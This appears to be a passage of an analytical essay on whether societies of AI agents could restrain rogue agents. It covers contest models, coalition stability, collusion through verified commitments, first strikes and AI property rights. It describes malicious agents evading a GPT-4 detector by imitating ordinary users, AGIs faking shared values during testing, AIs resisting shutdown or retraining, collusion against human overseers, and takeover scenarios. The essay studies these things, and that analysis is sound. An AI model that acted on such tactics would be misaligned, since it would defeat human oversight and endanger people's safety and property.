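Agents have to agree on a penalty before they can enforce it together. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents propose rules and vote on them every ten turns, then compared these groups with others whose rules an automated search had found in advance. In a public-goods game, the search produced a code that required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and spend one token to punish anyone who didn't. Groups under this code scored 0.47 and self-governing groups scored 0.38, on a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm and had a practical maximum of about 0.60.

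In 30 runs across three environments, the self-governing agents never proposed that members spend tokens to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to the agents' reluctance to make rules that punish their own members. Yet the agents did propose a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, so they didn't object to all penalties, though they didn't say who would impose this one. Spending tokens on punishment was also risky, because an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds.

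Reliably enforcing the code from the automated search became harmful when its rule no longer made sense. When the researchers changed the game so that the pool shrank contributions instead of multiplying them, agents under the code kept contributing and punishing those that didn't. They now scored 0.48, while the self-governing groups, which could see the new conditions, scored 0.54.

Agents may also support a penalty in general but be reluctant to apply it to a particular member. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes agents that share a limited resource and vote on laws, written as computer code, that can remove a member. When the ballot carried the usual one-line summary, which already said that the law deactivates agents, 55 per cent of votes favoured removal. Approval fell to 33 per cent when the ballot said that the law would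 remove a named agent, and to 8 per cent when it displayed the removal itself.

A community of such agents should settle its penalties before it knows who the first offender will be. The experiment is an imperfect comparison with dealing with rogues, though, because it was about sacrificing members to save a failing group, and reluctance to remove a harmless member is not a flaw.

### Rogues that learn from each other's punishment

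Expelling one rogue is harder when it has partners that learn from what happens to it. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), who are not the RepuNet team, simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones instructed to spread misinformation together. In a second setting, the malicious agents cheated customers of an online shop.

In centralised groups, a leader assigned tasks to the malicious agents. In decentralised groups, each agent watched its partners and decided for itself how to help. The decentralised groups did more damage in both settings, which the researchers attributed to the wider range of tactics these groups tried. Decentralised groups also have no leader whose removal would disrupt the rest.

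Halfway through some runs, the researchers put a warning on everything the malicious agents had posted. Misinformation then spread more slowly, and the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped growing. The malicious agents responded by writing many more new posts and choosing their words more carefully.

In other runs, a detector based on GPT-4 checked the agents every ten steps, and the platform banned those the detector judged malicious. The remaining malicious agents noticed that their partners had disappeared and began to imitate ordinary users. Over time the detector caught a smaller share of the malicious agents. Its reported accuracy fell only from about 95 to 91 per cent, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that accused nobody would have classified 90 per cent of the original population correctly.

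Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt. Their results support a weaker claim, because the warnings clearly reduced the damage even though the agents changed tactics. But the researchers knew exactly which posts were malicious, which gave the warnings an unrealistic advantage.

The malicious agents also shared written reflections on what had worked. When the researchers removed this sharing, the group did less harm and adapted less well. An enforcement coalition facing 100 such agents might therefore do better to cut off their communication before expelling them. Expelling all 100 would take 6,000 units, at 60 units each, and the remaining agents would learn from each expulsion.

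## When the community is stronger than the rogue

In the examples so far, a community could always expel a rogue by spending 60 units. A rogue with its own machines and keys can fight back, so a coalition might spend all 60 units and still lose.

### The odds in a fight

Economists model such struggles with a *contest function*, which converts the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. If a rogue commits R and the coalition commits C, a common version puts the rogue's chance at

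Rᵐ/(Rᵐ + Cᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive superior resources are. Suppose the rogue has 1 unit of resources and the coalition has 9. With m = 1, the rogue wins 10 per cent of the time. With m = 2, it wins 1/(1 + 81), or about 1.2 per cent, of the time, and with m = ½ it wins 25 per cent of the time.

A high m helps whichever side brings more resources to the fight, and that may be the rogue. If most of the community stays out of the fight and the coalition has only half the rogue's resources, the rogue wins 67 per cent of the time with m = 1 and 80 per cent with m = 2.

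Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) point out that the effort in these formulas can itself be produced from many inputs, so R and C don't have to be sums of money. For AI agents, the inputs would include computing power, access keys and knowledge of software flaws. An agent with a tenth of the machines could therefore have much more than a tenth of the fighting strength.

Deterring a rogue takes a bigger advantage than beating one. The agent in the earlier example gained on average by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. To reduce its chance to 1 per cent, the coalition would need 99 times the rogue's resources if m is 1, or about 10 times if m is 2. A coalition with 9 times the rogue's resources would win nearly every fight but still not deter this agent.

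If a successful takeover is permanent, the community also has to defeat every attempt. Suppose rogues try one after another, each with a ninth of the community's strength, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one has succeeded passes 50% after 7 attempts if m is 1, and after 57 if m is 2.

The economist Hirshleifer showed that in these formulas, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before when m is below 1, but at first adds more when m is above 1. Against a coalition of 9, a rogue that grows from 1 unit to 2 raises its chance of winning from 10 to 18 per cent if m is 1. If m is 2, its chance almost quadruples, from 1.2 to 4.7 per cent. So where superior resources are decisive, a weak rogue has a strong reason to stay quiet and build up before it fights.

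The formula above depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources. Hirshleifer complained that economists had ignored an equally interesting family of formulas, in which the odds depend on the difference. The choice matters in a growing economy. If both sides double their resources, the rogue's chances stay the same under the ratio formula but fall under the other family, because the difference has doubled. Economists have rarely estimated either family from real wars, and fights between programs may follow neither, so any value of m for a society of agents is a guess.

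### Why defenders need to fight together

A contest function treats the coalition as one lump of resources. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when the lump arrives in pieces. In his model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other side:

dR/dt = −kC and dC/dt = −kR.

Here k is the rate at which one unit knocks out enemy units, and it is the same for both sides. R² and C² therefore both shrink at the rate 2kRC, so the difference between them stays constant until one side is gone, a result known as Lanchester's *square law*.

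A rogue with 4 units of strength beats ten defenders with 1 unit each if it fights them one at a time. Each fight takes 1 off the square of its strength, so it ends with √(16 − 10), or about 2.4 units. If the ten fight together, the square of their combined strength is 100 against the rogue's 16. They win and keep √(100 − 16), or about 9.2 units, so they lose less than one unit in total.

They don't all have to arrive at once. Five arriving together would be enough, since they already outnumber the rogue. Arriving in pairs would also work, but with much heavier losses. Each pair takes 4 off the square of the rogue's strength, so the first three pairs are destroyed, the fourth pair and the rogue destroy each other, and the fifth pair survives.

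The law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy. At a narrow entrance where only one unit from each side can fight at a time, each exchange removes one from both sides, and the rogue of 4 loses to the ten in whatever order they arrive. An attack on a single well-guarded server might be more like this, in which case unity would matter less than numbers.

But captured computers can change sides, unlike Lanchester's soldiers. If the rogue fights the defenders one at a time and each one it beats joins it intact, it has √15 + 1, or about 4.9 units, after the first fight, and 13.3 after all ten instead of 2.4. The remaining defenders could still win by uniting after the third defeat, when they have 7 units against 6.7. After the fourth, they would lose, with 6 units against 7.6.

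Software can take over computers very quickly. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Those computers all had the same flaw, so having more of them would only have given the worm more victims. Each member adds to a coalition's strength only if the members differ enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them.

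### When the rogue grows faster

Even a small rogue can become dangerous if it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of all resources and doubles them every month, while the other 99 per cent doubles every four months. The two sides are equal after t months, when

2^t = 99 × 2^(t/4).

This gives t = (4/3) × log₂ 99, or about 8.8 months. If only a tenth of the others respond, the rogue has to match 9.9 per cent instead of 99, which takes 4.4 months. Each time the response halves, the rogue reaches parity 1.3 months sooner.

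Parity is a late deadline, because the rogue's chances rise well before then. The table uses the contest function with m = 2.

| Month | Rogue's resources | Everyone else's | Rogue's chance if all respond | Rogue's chance if a tenth respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 140 | 0.08% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 198 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 6 | 64 | 280 | 5% | 84% |
| 8 | 256 | 396 | 29% | 98% |

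A community that took six months to notice the rogue and agree on a response would probably still win if everyone joined in, but probably lose if only a tenth did. Free-riding is therefore much more dangerous against a rogue that grows than against one that stays the same size.

No agent is likely to double its resources every month for long, since that means growing about 4,000-fold in a year, and chips and power stations take time to build. But a rogue's resources could also jump. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention studies that put the largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers) at up to 350,000 machines. They also note that an AGI could spend all its money on renting computers for a brief period and become far stronger than its budget would suggest. Even a brief increase matters because a rogue needs superior strength only while the fight lasts.

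### Sudden or gradual takeoff

People have long disagreed about how fast advanced AI will gain power. Following earlier writers, Sotala and Yampolskiy define a *soft takeoff* as one in which AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them along the way. In a *hard takeoff*, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. They think integrating AGIs into society can work only in a soft takeoff, because otherwise a small group of AGIs could take control before the society had formed.

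Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter at length in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks a sudden rise is likely. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he argues that natural selection made humans more intelligent through a process that hardly changed, and that people have never been able to alter their basic mental machinery much. A mind that could edit itself directly could also improve the way it improves. Hanson has suggested that AGI might make the economy double in months rather than years, but he doubts this would be a major risk to humanity and compares it to the Industrial Revolution.

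Both of them expect very fast growth by today's standards, but for a community that polices itself, it matters more whether the growth is shared. If the rogue and everyone else double every month, the rogue stays at 1 per cent for ever. If the rogue doubles every three months and the others every four, the rogue takes more than six and a half years to match the others combined. The community is in trouble if one agent grows much faster than the rest, whatever the general pace.

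Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three routes to a hard takeoff, which differ in how easily one agent could keep the gains to itself. The first is a hardware overhang, in which cheap computers are already plentiful when somebody writes the software for AGI, so thousands or millions of copies can start at once. The software's owner could keep it secret, or sell it and spread the gains. The second is a speed explosion, in which machines design faster machines, which design the next generation sooner. This requires factories, and it would be hard to run a whole chip industry without suppliers and customers noticing. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which an AGI designs a more intelligent successor and the successor does the same. That could happen inside one data centre, so it is the route most likely to produce the lone leader that Yudkowsky fears.

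A gradual start would be little reassurance. If AI did half the work of AI research instantly and people did the other half, research could go at most twice as fast as before. If the human share fell to 1 per cent, it could go up to 100 times as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the modest early acceleration could give a false sense of security. They say that cutting the human share from 50 to 1 per cent could make development ninety-nine times faster, although Amdahl's law, which they cite, gives at most 50. Either way, several rivals could stay level for years until one removed the last human bottleneck a few months before the others.

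Nick Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. A rival three months behind won't have begun a week-long takeoff by the time the leader finishes, but it will be close behind throughout a ten-year one. A leader far enough ahead to take over the world has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and can use it to become a singleton, which no outside coalition is strong enough to punish.

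Test scores for released models are a poor guide to how close the leading systems are in this sense. Two models could score the same even if one developer had ten times the computing power or a much better model that it used only internally. The speed at which one developer's improvements reach the others would be a better guide, because it determines whether a lead grows or shrinks.

The attack on Hugging Face ended quickly, but it was a weak test of what defenders could do against an agent determined to grow. Most of the attackers stopped for unknown reasons, and growth wasn't their main aim.

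### Which coalitions hold together

If a coalition is strong enough to beat a rogue, some of its members may also be strong enough to turn on the others. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) modelled this problem for political regimes without strong institutions. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. The survivors then face the same choice among themselves, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop.

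Under these rules, two members of unequal power can't stay together, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and expels the weaker. But three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all stay, because none has more than half of the total of 12 and no two will join to expel the third. The members with 3 and 4 could together expel the one with 5, but then 4 would expel 3, so 3 foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason.

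If a newcomer with a power of 10 arrives, the original three hold 12 of the total power of 22, which is enough to expel it. The newcomer might look for allies, but it is stronger than any two of the others combined, so whoever helped it would be at its mercy afterwards. The three therefore stick together and expel the newcomer, even though it is the strongest of the four. If there were only three agents, with powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest would have more than half of the total of 15 and would rule alone.

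A small change in relative power can switch one outcome to the other. The members with power 3 and 4 are safe as long as the third has no more than 7. If the third starts at 5 and doubles its power every month while the others double theirs every four months, it passes their combined power in about 20 days.

A weak newcomer can be just as disruptive. If an agent with a power of 2 joins the original three, the members with 2, 3 and 4 together have 9 of the total 14. These three would be stable on their own for the same reason as before. In the model, each member also prefers a smaller ruling group, because its share of the spoils depends on its share of the group's power. So they expel the strongest member, with 5, even though it has done nothing wrong.

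The coalitions in the model choose whom to expel by strength and ignore conduct, which is a problem for anyone who wants a balance of power to keep order. A society of agents that worked this way would expel honest members and keep rogues that happened to be useful allies. The coalitions hold together because each member fears what would happen if one of them left, and that fear can be a more dependable motive than goodwill. But to restrain rogues, agents would also need a rule about misconduct and a reason to follow it when another expulsion would be more profitable.

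### Deals among the strong

The newcomer with a power of 10 had no allies because nobody could trust it to keep a promise. If it could prove to the member with 5 that it would share the winnings, the two would have 15 of the 22 units of power and could expel the others.

Authoritarian rulers often offer to share power with a challenger. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that, besides dividing the spoils, such a deal must shift enough power to the challenger to deter the ruler from breaking it, for example by letting the challenger control some policy decisions or by strengthening a third party that can enforce the agreement. When institutions are weak, rulers can't easily make these concessions believable, so the deal may rest on whatever force the challenger already has.

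Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could overcome this difficulty. If they could verify one another's commitments, they could agree to stop fighting, act together and divide the gains. They would then behave like one party towards everyone outside the agreement, and humans who had hoped to play one AI off against another would face all of them at once.

A simple program shows how a verified commitment could work. Before playing, it reads the other player's code and cooperates if that code is identical to its own. Otherwise it defects. Two copies of this program will cooperate even in a game they play only once, and neither owner can gain by secretly rewriting their copy, because the other copy would then defect. The method is fragile, since one extra space in either copy would make both defect. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that programs that aren't identical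 could cooperate by proving facts about each other's code.

Today's AI agents are far from this. Their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that an agent will keep a promise. An agent would also need to be sure that the code it had inspected was the code actually running. Cryptographic signatures like those on OpenAI's message board don't solve the problem, because a verified sender can still lie. These limits don't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which is about much more capable systems, but they do leave a period of unknown length in which powerful agents would have to rely on trust or force.

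Copies of one model may not need proofs, because an agent that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself can ask what it would do in the other's place. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that AGIs of similar design could plausibly coordinate better than humans do, and that this might be enough to give them the advantage even if they weren't superintelligent.

Eric Drexler replies that collusion among diverse systems is fragile. A secret agreement has to hold even though its members want and know different things, and a single member may be able to expose it. If each of ten conspirators independently has a 95 per cent chance of staying loyal, the chance that all ten stay loyal is about 60 per cent. With a hundred conspirators, it is about 0.6 per cent.

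Those odds depend on the members being independent, so they are a poor guide to how a hundred copies of one model would behave. They also depend on a defector speaking up and on somebody listening. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm had nobody to listen to them, and none of OpenAI's attackers is known to have told a human. Drexler is probably right that diverse agents would find it hard to keep a conspiracy together against people looking for one. Developers would have to keep the agents diverse and give any defector someone to tell.

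People could also make collusion riskier by sending agents fake invitations to conspire. In their review of ways to control AGIs, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar proposal by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues to set out "honey-pots", tempting resources that the AGI has orders not to touch. Suppose an agent gains 10 by joining a real conspiracy and loses 90 by accepting a fake invitation. It should refuse if it thinks that more than one invitation in ten is fake. This defence would stop working if agents learned to verify each other's intentions, because they could then tell real invitations from fake ones.

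Armstrong and colleagues also suggested giving several different AGIs the same problem and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, one of the AGIs may be trying to deceive its overseers. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the AGIs would give matching answers whether they were honest or conspiring successfully.

### Striking first

A coalition that can defeat a powerful agent also gives that agent a reason to attack first. In the earlier example, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 face a newcomer with 10. If Lanchester's law decides the fight, whichever side moves first wins, and both sides know this. If the three members attack together, the square of their combined power is 144 against the newcomer's 100, so they win with about 6.6 units of power left. If the newcomer catches them separately, it faces squares of 9, 16 and 25, which add up to only 50, so it beats all three and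 has about 7.1 units left.

Even if the newcomer has no wish to harm anyone, it knows that the others fear it, and it may decide that waiting is too dangerous. The others can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act quickly. The newcomer also has reason to hide its growth, but if the others discovered this, they would have more grounds to suspect it.

Rapid growth makes the pressure worse. Suppose two AIs of equal strength could fight over resources worth 100, and that a fight would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer an equal split. Now suppose one is growing faster and will soon win 80 per cent of the time. The slower one could then expect only 16 from a fight, and the faster one could use this to demand a larger share. Unless the faster AI can bind itself to the original split, the slower one does better by attacking now.

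Verified commitments would remove this reason to fight. The technology that would let powerful AIs collude against everyone else could therefore also keep them from starting a war. Humans might benefit from the peace without being part of the agreement. Whether the AIs would protect anyone else depends on their goals.

The Foresight Institute opposes a singleton partly because fear of one could provoke a nuclear first strike. It sees this danger as an example of a general rule that people with entrenched interests oppose whatever threatens them. A project to build a benevolent singleton would face the same hostility as a malicious one.

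The economist James Miller, whose argument Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, thinks that a country losing the race to build AGI might start a nuclear war even if it expected to lose most of its own people in the retaliation. Suppose, for example, that a country puts its loss at 60 if it strikes first and at 100 if a rival's AI takes over. Striking has the lower expected loss if the country thinks a takeover is more than 60 per cent likely. If it regards a takeover as ten times worse, at 1,000, that threshold falls to 6 per cent. A country that fears total and permanent defeat can therefore see very weak evidence as enough reason to strike.

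The Foresight Institute prefers a world of many small powers, where no one comes close enough to dominance to provoke an attack. This would help if it could be achieved, since under the contest function an agent with a hundredth of the world's resources has little hope of winning and is hardly worth attacking. But such a world defends itself against a fast-growing agent by acting early, while the agent is still weak. The evidence against the agent is also weakest then, and the agent can't distinguish early enforcement from a first strike.

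Better information could make rivals less afraid of each other. Carl Shulman, in work that Sotala and Yampolskiy review, suggests using AIs as treaty inspectors. A government could give such an inspector unlimited access to its secrets, because the inspector would be able to report only treaty violations. The plan depends on governments trusting the inspectors, and Miller expects that most countries would cheat on an AGI treaty because secret development is so easy. Shulman also thinks the inspectors could help establish a regime able to enforce treaties effectively across the world, which would make that regime a singleton.

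## Whose interests the community would protect

A coalition that can defeat any rogue still has to decide which acts to punish. Suppose an agent drains a pension fund whose members are all human and takes nothing from other AIs. The other agents could easily stop it, but whether they would depends on what they have in common.

The agents may share only a wish for order among themselves, in which case they would punish theft from one another and ignore theft from the pensioners. They may share a rule against stealing from anyone, including humans, and would then act against the thief even if they didn't care about the pensioners. Or they may care about human welfare itself. They would then also object if the thief legally sold the pensioners a terrible investment, which a rule against theft doesn't cover.

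The agents on OpenAI's message board, which respected one another's files while breaking into another company's servers, had only order among themselves.

Some people object that collective control depends on shared values, usually meaning that the agents would have to care about humans. The best reply is that the agents would only need to share a rule.

### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson (2009) made that reply in *Prefer Law to Values*, after a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property, and would hardly choose it by reading a survey of the inhabitants' beliefs. Hanson would judge robots, including AIs, the same way. As long as they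 aren't vastly more capable than people, he wants them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because that makes them good partners. What they want matters little to him if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange.

Later, when robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to offer. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire in, where retirees need their neighbours to respect their property but not to value their skills. Humans would live on what they already owned, and in a very rich universe even a modest "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life. This depends on robots applying the same law to humans as to one another. They have a selfish reason to do so if making an exception for humans would weaken the law that protects robots from each other.

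Hanson, who compares robots to immigrants, says he would worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn the law or were unhappy enough to revolt. Vastly more capable robots could presumably do either. He also remarks that people don't really like wild animals, which can't obey the law and are hard to form productive relations with. Humans could obey the law, but an AI with no use for their work might otherwise see them much as people see wild animals.

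One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is most useful if respect for law is easier to build than concern for people. It may be, since "don't take what belongs to others" is easier to check than "look after humans". But the difference is smaller than this comparison suggests. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, points out that judges need a great deal of common sense to apply laws as legislators meant them.

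### Why the young don't rob the old

Younger people have several reasons to leave the savings of retired people alone. Many of them love somebody who is retired, and retired people vote. Younger people also expect to grow old themselves, and if they help abolish the property rights of the old, they will lack those rights when they are old.

Suppose a worker would gain 10 now by robbing the old but lose 50 in forty years as a result. If the worker values a gain a year from now at 97 per cent of the same gain today, the later loss counts as about 15 today, which outweighs the gain of 10. At 95 per cent, the loss counts as only 6.4, so the worker is better off robbing. So even among people, expecting to grow old restrains only those who are fairly patient.

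An AI will never become human, but it may become obsolete. A model that leads its field this year could be far behind in three years, with property it can't defend or earn again. An AI that expects this has a reason to want a law that protects the weak. That reason mostly disappears if the AI expects regular upgrades, or expects its owner to delete it once there is a better model.

If AIs took over all the work, humanity would also retire all at once. When a person retires today, younger people still staff the police and the courts. If everyone retired, AIs would enforce the laws that protect humans.

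### Who would enforce the law

Sotala and Yampolskiy base their main objection on this point. They start from the possibility that some AGIs will never adopt benevolent and cooperative values, whatever society they live in. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, since an AGI could understand what humans want and still disagree, as people often do with each other. It could also pretend to share human values while it was being tested.

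People also have no reliable way to instil values, even in each other. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that most cult members eventually leave, and that therapy may make psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills. Incentives and threats often support moral education where it works, but they might have little effect on an AGI much stronger than its teachers.

A society that includes such AGIs needs strong enforcement, which humans and narrow AIs (those built for particular tasks) couldn't provide for long. Some of the enforcers would therefore have to be AGIs that reliably conform to human values, and building those is the problem the proposal was meant to avoid. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the right design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff, and they conclude that researchers should concentrate on design.

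This is a serious objection to anyone who promises safety without safe design. The conclusion about priorities is weaker, because it treats safe design as something researchers either have or lack. Suppose a method has a 60 per cent chance of producing an AI that will defend humans. Nobody should want to give a single AI made this way control of the world. But if 101 equally strong AIs each had an independent 60 per cent chance, most of them would defend humans about 98 per cent of the time. A community could therefore make a mediocre method much safer.

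It could also make a bad method worse. If each AI had only a 40 per cent chance of being a defender, the defenders would have a majority about 2 per cent of the time. If all 101 AIs shared the same flaws, they would be no safer than one.

### When the indifferent decide

Agents that would defend humans may not even hold a majority of power. Suppose they hold 30 per cent, agents that would rob humans hold 25 per cent, and agents that don't care either way hold the other 45, leaving humans with none.

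If the indifferent agents stay out of the fight, the defenders have only a small advantage. Under the contest function with m = 2, the robbers win 41 per cent of the time. They would win 10 per cent of the time if all the indifferent agents joined the defenders, and 84 per cent if all of them joined the robbers. A partly aligned population could therefore be enough, but the two sides would be equal if a ninth of the indifferent agents joined the robbers and the rest stayed out.

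These shares could also change. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the worry that competition among many AGIs would favour those least burdened by goals such as respecting human values. If the robbers' power grew by 15 per cent a year and the defenders' by 10 per cent, the robbers would catch up in about four years.

The indifferent agents don't care about humans, so they act only on their own interests. Suppose AIs own 10 units of wealth for each point of power, or 1,000 in total, and humans own 60. If the robbers and the indifferent agents took everything humans own and divided it by power, they would get about 0.86 units per point. An indifferent agent might fear that this would set a precedent and that it would be robbed next. It should refuse to take part if it thinks the robbery would raise its chance of later losing its own 10 units per point by more than about 9 percentage points.

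This calculation assumes that the robbery succeeds and costs nothing. It also depends on how much humans own. If humans owned 1,000 units, as much as all the AIs together, the loot would come to about 14 per point. An agent that could use its share immediately would then join even if it were certain to lose its own 10 later. Hanson expected humans to own a small fraction of the world's wealth, which would make them less worth robbing.

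The robbers could make a better offer. If they mainly wanted humans out of the way, they could give all the loot, about 1.33 per point, to the indifferent agents. Humans could pay those agents to refuse, but if nothing else held the agents back, matching the offer would cost humans everything they own. Humans could pay less if the indifferent agents feared that the robbery would set a precedent. If those agents think it adds 10 percentage points to their own risk, they count this as a loss of 1 per point. Humans then have to pay them only a third of a unit per point, or 15 in total, and keep three quarters of their wealth.

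Fear of a precedent is subject to the free-rider problem. A small agent that expects the robbery to succeed without its help will suffer from the precedent whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take a share of the loot. Fear restrains it only if its own choice might decide the outcome, or if the others will punish it for joining.

### Would robbing humans frighten AIs?

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would have good reason to fear the precedent set by seizing property. He points out that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy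 would collapse. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who took over industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Within a few years, Lenin had retreated from abolishing property.

If this is right, AIs could leave humans their wealth without liking them or needing their work, but only if they saw robbing humans as a threat to AIs. Assadi considers the possibility that AIs might instead agree that only AIs can own property, which would let them rob humans and still trust one another. He replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that coalitions might include both humans and AIs.

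One of Assadi's historical examples suggests that he is too optimistic about this. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States took land from the Cherokees and other tribes that had made treaties with it, and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans because other tribes then took American offers less seriously, which worsened the Indian Wars. But it frightened other tribes, while white landowners seem to have gone on trusting their own title deeds. People who resemble the victims of a robbery learn that they are in danger too, but most AIs may not think they resemble humans. AIs that expect newer models to overtake them are the most likely to see a resemblance.

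Assadi accepts that the colonists of nineteenth-century Tasmania may have gained by taking everything. The Tasmanians had far simpler technology and no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. He infers that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined organisations that also included people. He compares the second case to that of a man selling ice cream on the beach, who is safe from Amazon although it is far better organised. This is a fair description of the present economy, but courts and police that Amazon doesn't own also protect the ice-cream seller.

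### Giving AIs something to lose

Under current law, AIs own nothing and are themselves the property of companies, so an AI has no property of its own to fear for. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing this by giving AIs some of the rights corporations have, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

They argue that the present arrangement encourages conflict. A company that owns an AI whose goals partly differ from the company's has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better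 by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple ban on deleting AIs would solve this. For exploited AIs to prefer obedience to rebellion, humans would have to give them at least 1,000, the amount they would get from a fight. If a lone attack is worth 5,000 to humans, giving up 1,000 leaves them with 4,000, which is more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving AIs alone. If it is worth 3,999, they are left with only 2,999. Humans might also withdraw the protection whenever it became inconvenient.

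Trade is different because it creates new wealth. In the model, each honest exchange brings each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is wrong if agents discount the future at a constant rate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, trading forever is worth only 300 to each side.

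The discount factor must be at least 0.9994 for trade to be worth 5,000. This condition is harder to meet the less often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, each has to value a gain next year at about 80 per cent or more of the same gain today, which many agents might do. If they trade once a year, each has to value it at 99.94 per cent or more.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. If trade is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to trade. If trade is worth 5,100, that figure rises to 91 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help as a *Schelling point*, an outcome that each side chooses because it expects the other to choose it.

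The model treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by saying that copies with identical goals could coordinate well enough to act as one. In a society of agents with different goals, an AI that gains little from trade might attack even if most others wanted peace. Rights would then help mainly by giving the other AIs something to protect. Rights would also make fines possible, since an AI must own something to pay a fine.

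Owning things may make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Whether a stake in the economy would have the same effect on AIs is unknown.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply called it a key question whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. The article concedes that if humans had nothing left to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing what humans own. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might delay this with a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources AIs want if AIs took over.

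Assadi's argument doesn't require humans to remain useful, because it relies on AIs fearing for their own property. If AIs grow so wealthy that humans end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth, humans have less to trade, which weakens Salib and Goldstein's case, but they are also less worth robbing, which strengthens Assadi's.

Assadi also thinks that rights would encourage companies to build better AIs. If AIs kept their wages, a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to repay it, so it would try to build AIs that wanted to. This might increase the number of AIs willing to defend humans, but an AI could be loyal to its developer and indifferent to everyone else.

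*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that rights would reduce the risks of deception and manipulation. Less deception would help other agents notice misconduct, provided the AIs could get most of what they wanted legally. An AI whose goal required breaking the law would still have to hide that goal.

### Harms that the law allows

Even if AIs adopted a property law that covered humans and enforced it perfectly, people could still lose nearly everything through the manipulation and bad bargains that Sotala and Yampolskiy warn about. No single bargain would have to look alarming. A family that earned nothing and lost 5 per cent of its wealth this way each year would have about 8 per cent left after fifty years.

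The AIs responsible wouldn't be rogues, because they wouldn't have broken any rules. A community that enforced contracts strictly would even help them collect their debts.

Human law offers some protection against this. Courts can cancel contracts that rest on fraud, and some countries require financial advisers to act in their clients' interests. AIs could enforce similar rules, but legislators wrote the existing ones for sellers who aren't vastly cleverer than their customers. People could also hire AI advisers to warn them about bad deals. Those advisers would have to be on their clients' side, which brings back the problem of safe design. It would be a smaller problem, though, since an adviser could prevent many of these losses just by recognising a bad offer and telling its client to refuse.

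Advice is less useful if an AI has changed what the client wants. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGIs might become better at changing human values than humans are at changing theirs. They note that mass media already spread ideals of rare body types, which make many people unhappy with their own bodies. AGIs with a deep understanding of psychology could spread values that gave AGIs more power, regardless of the effect on human well-being. Peterson and colleagues would judge voluntary dealings by whether they leave people better off by their own standards. An AI that can change those standards could meet this test while doing things its customers would have hated before the change.

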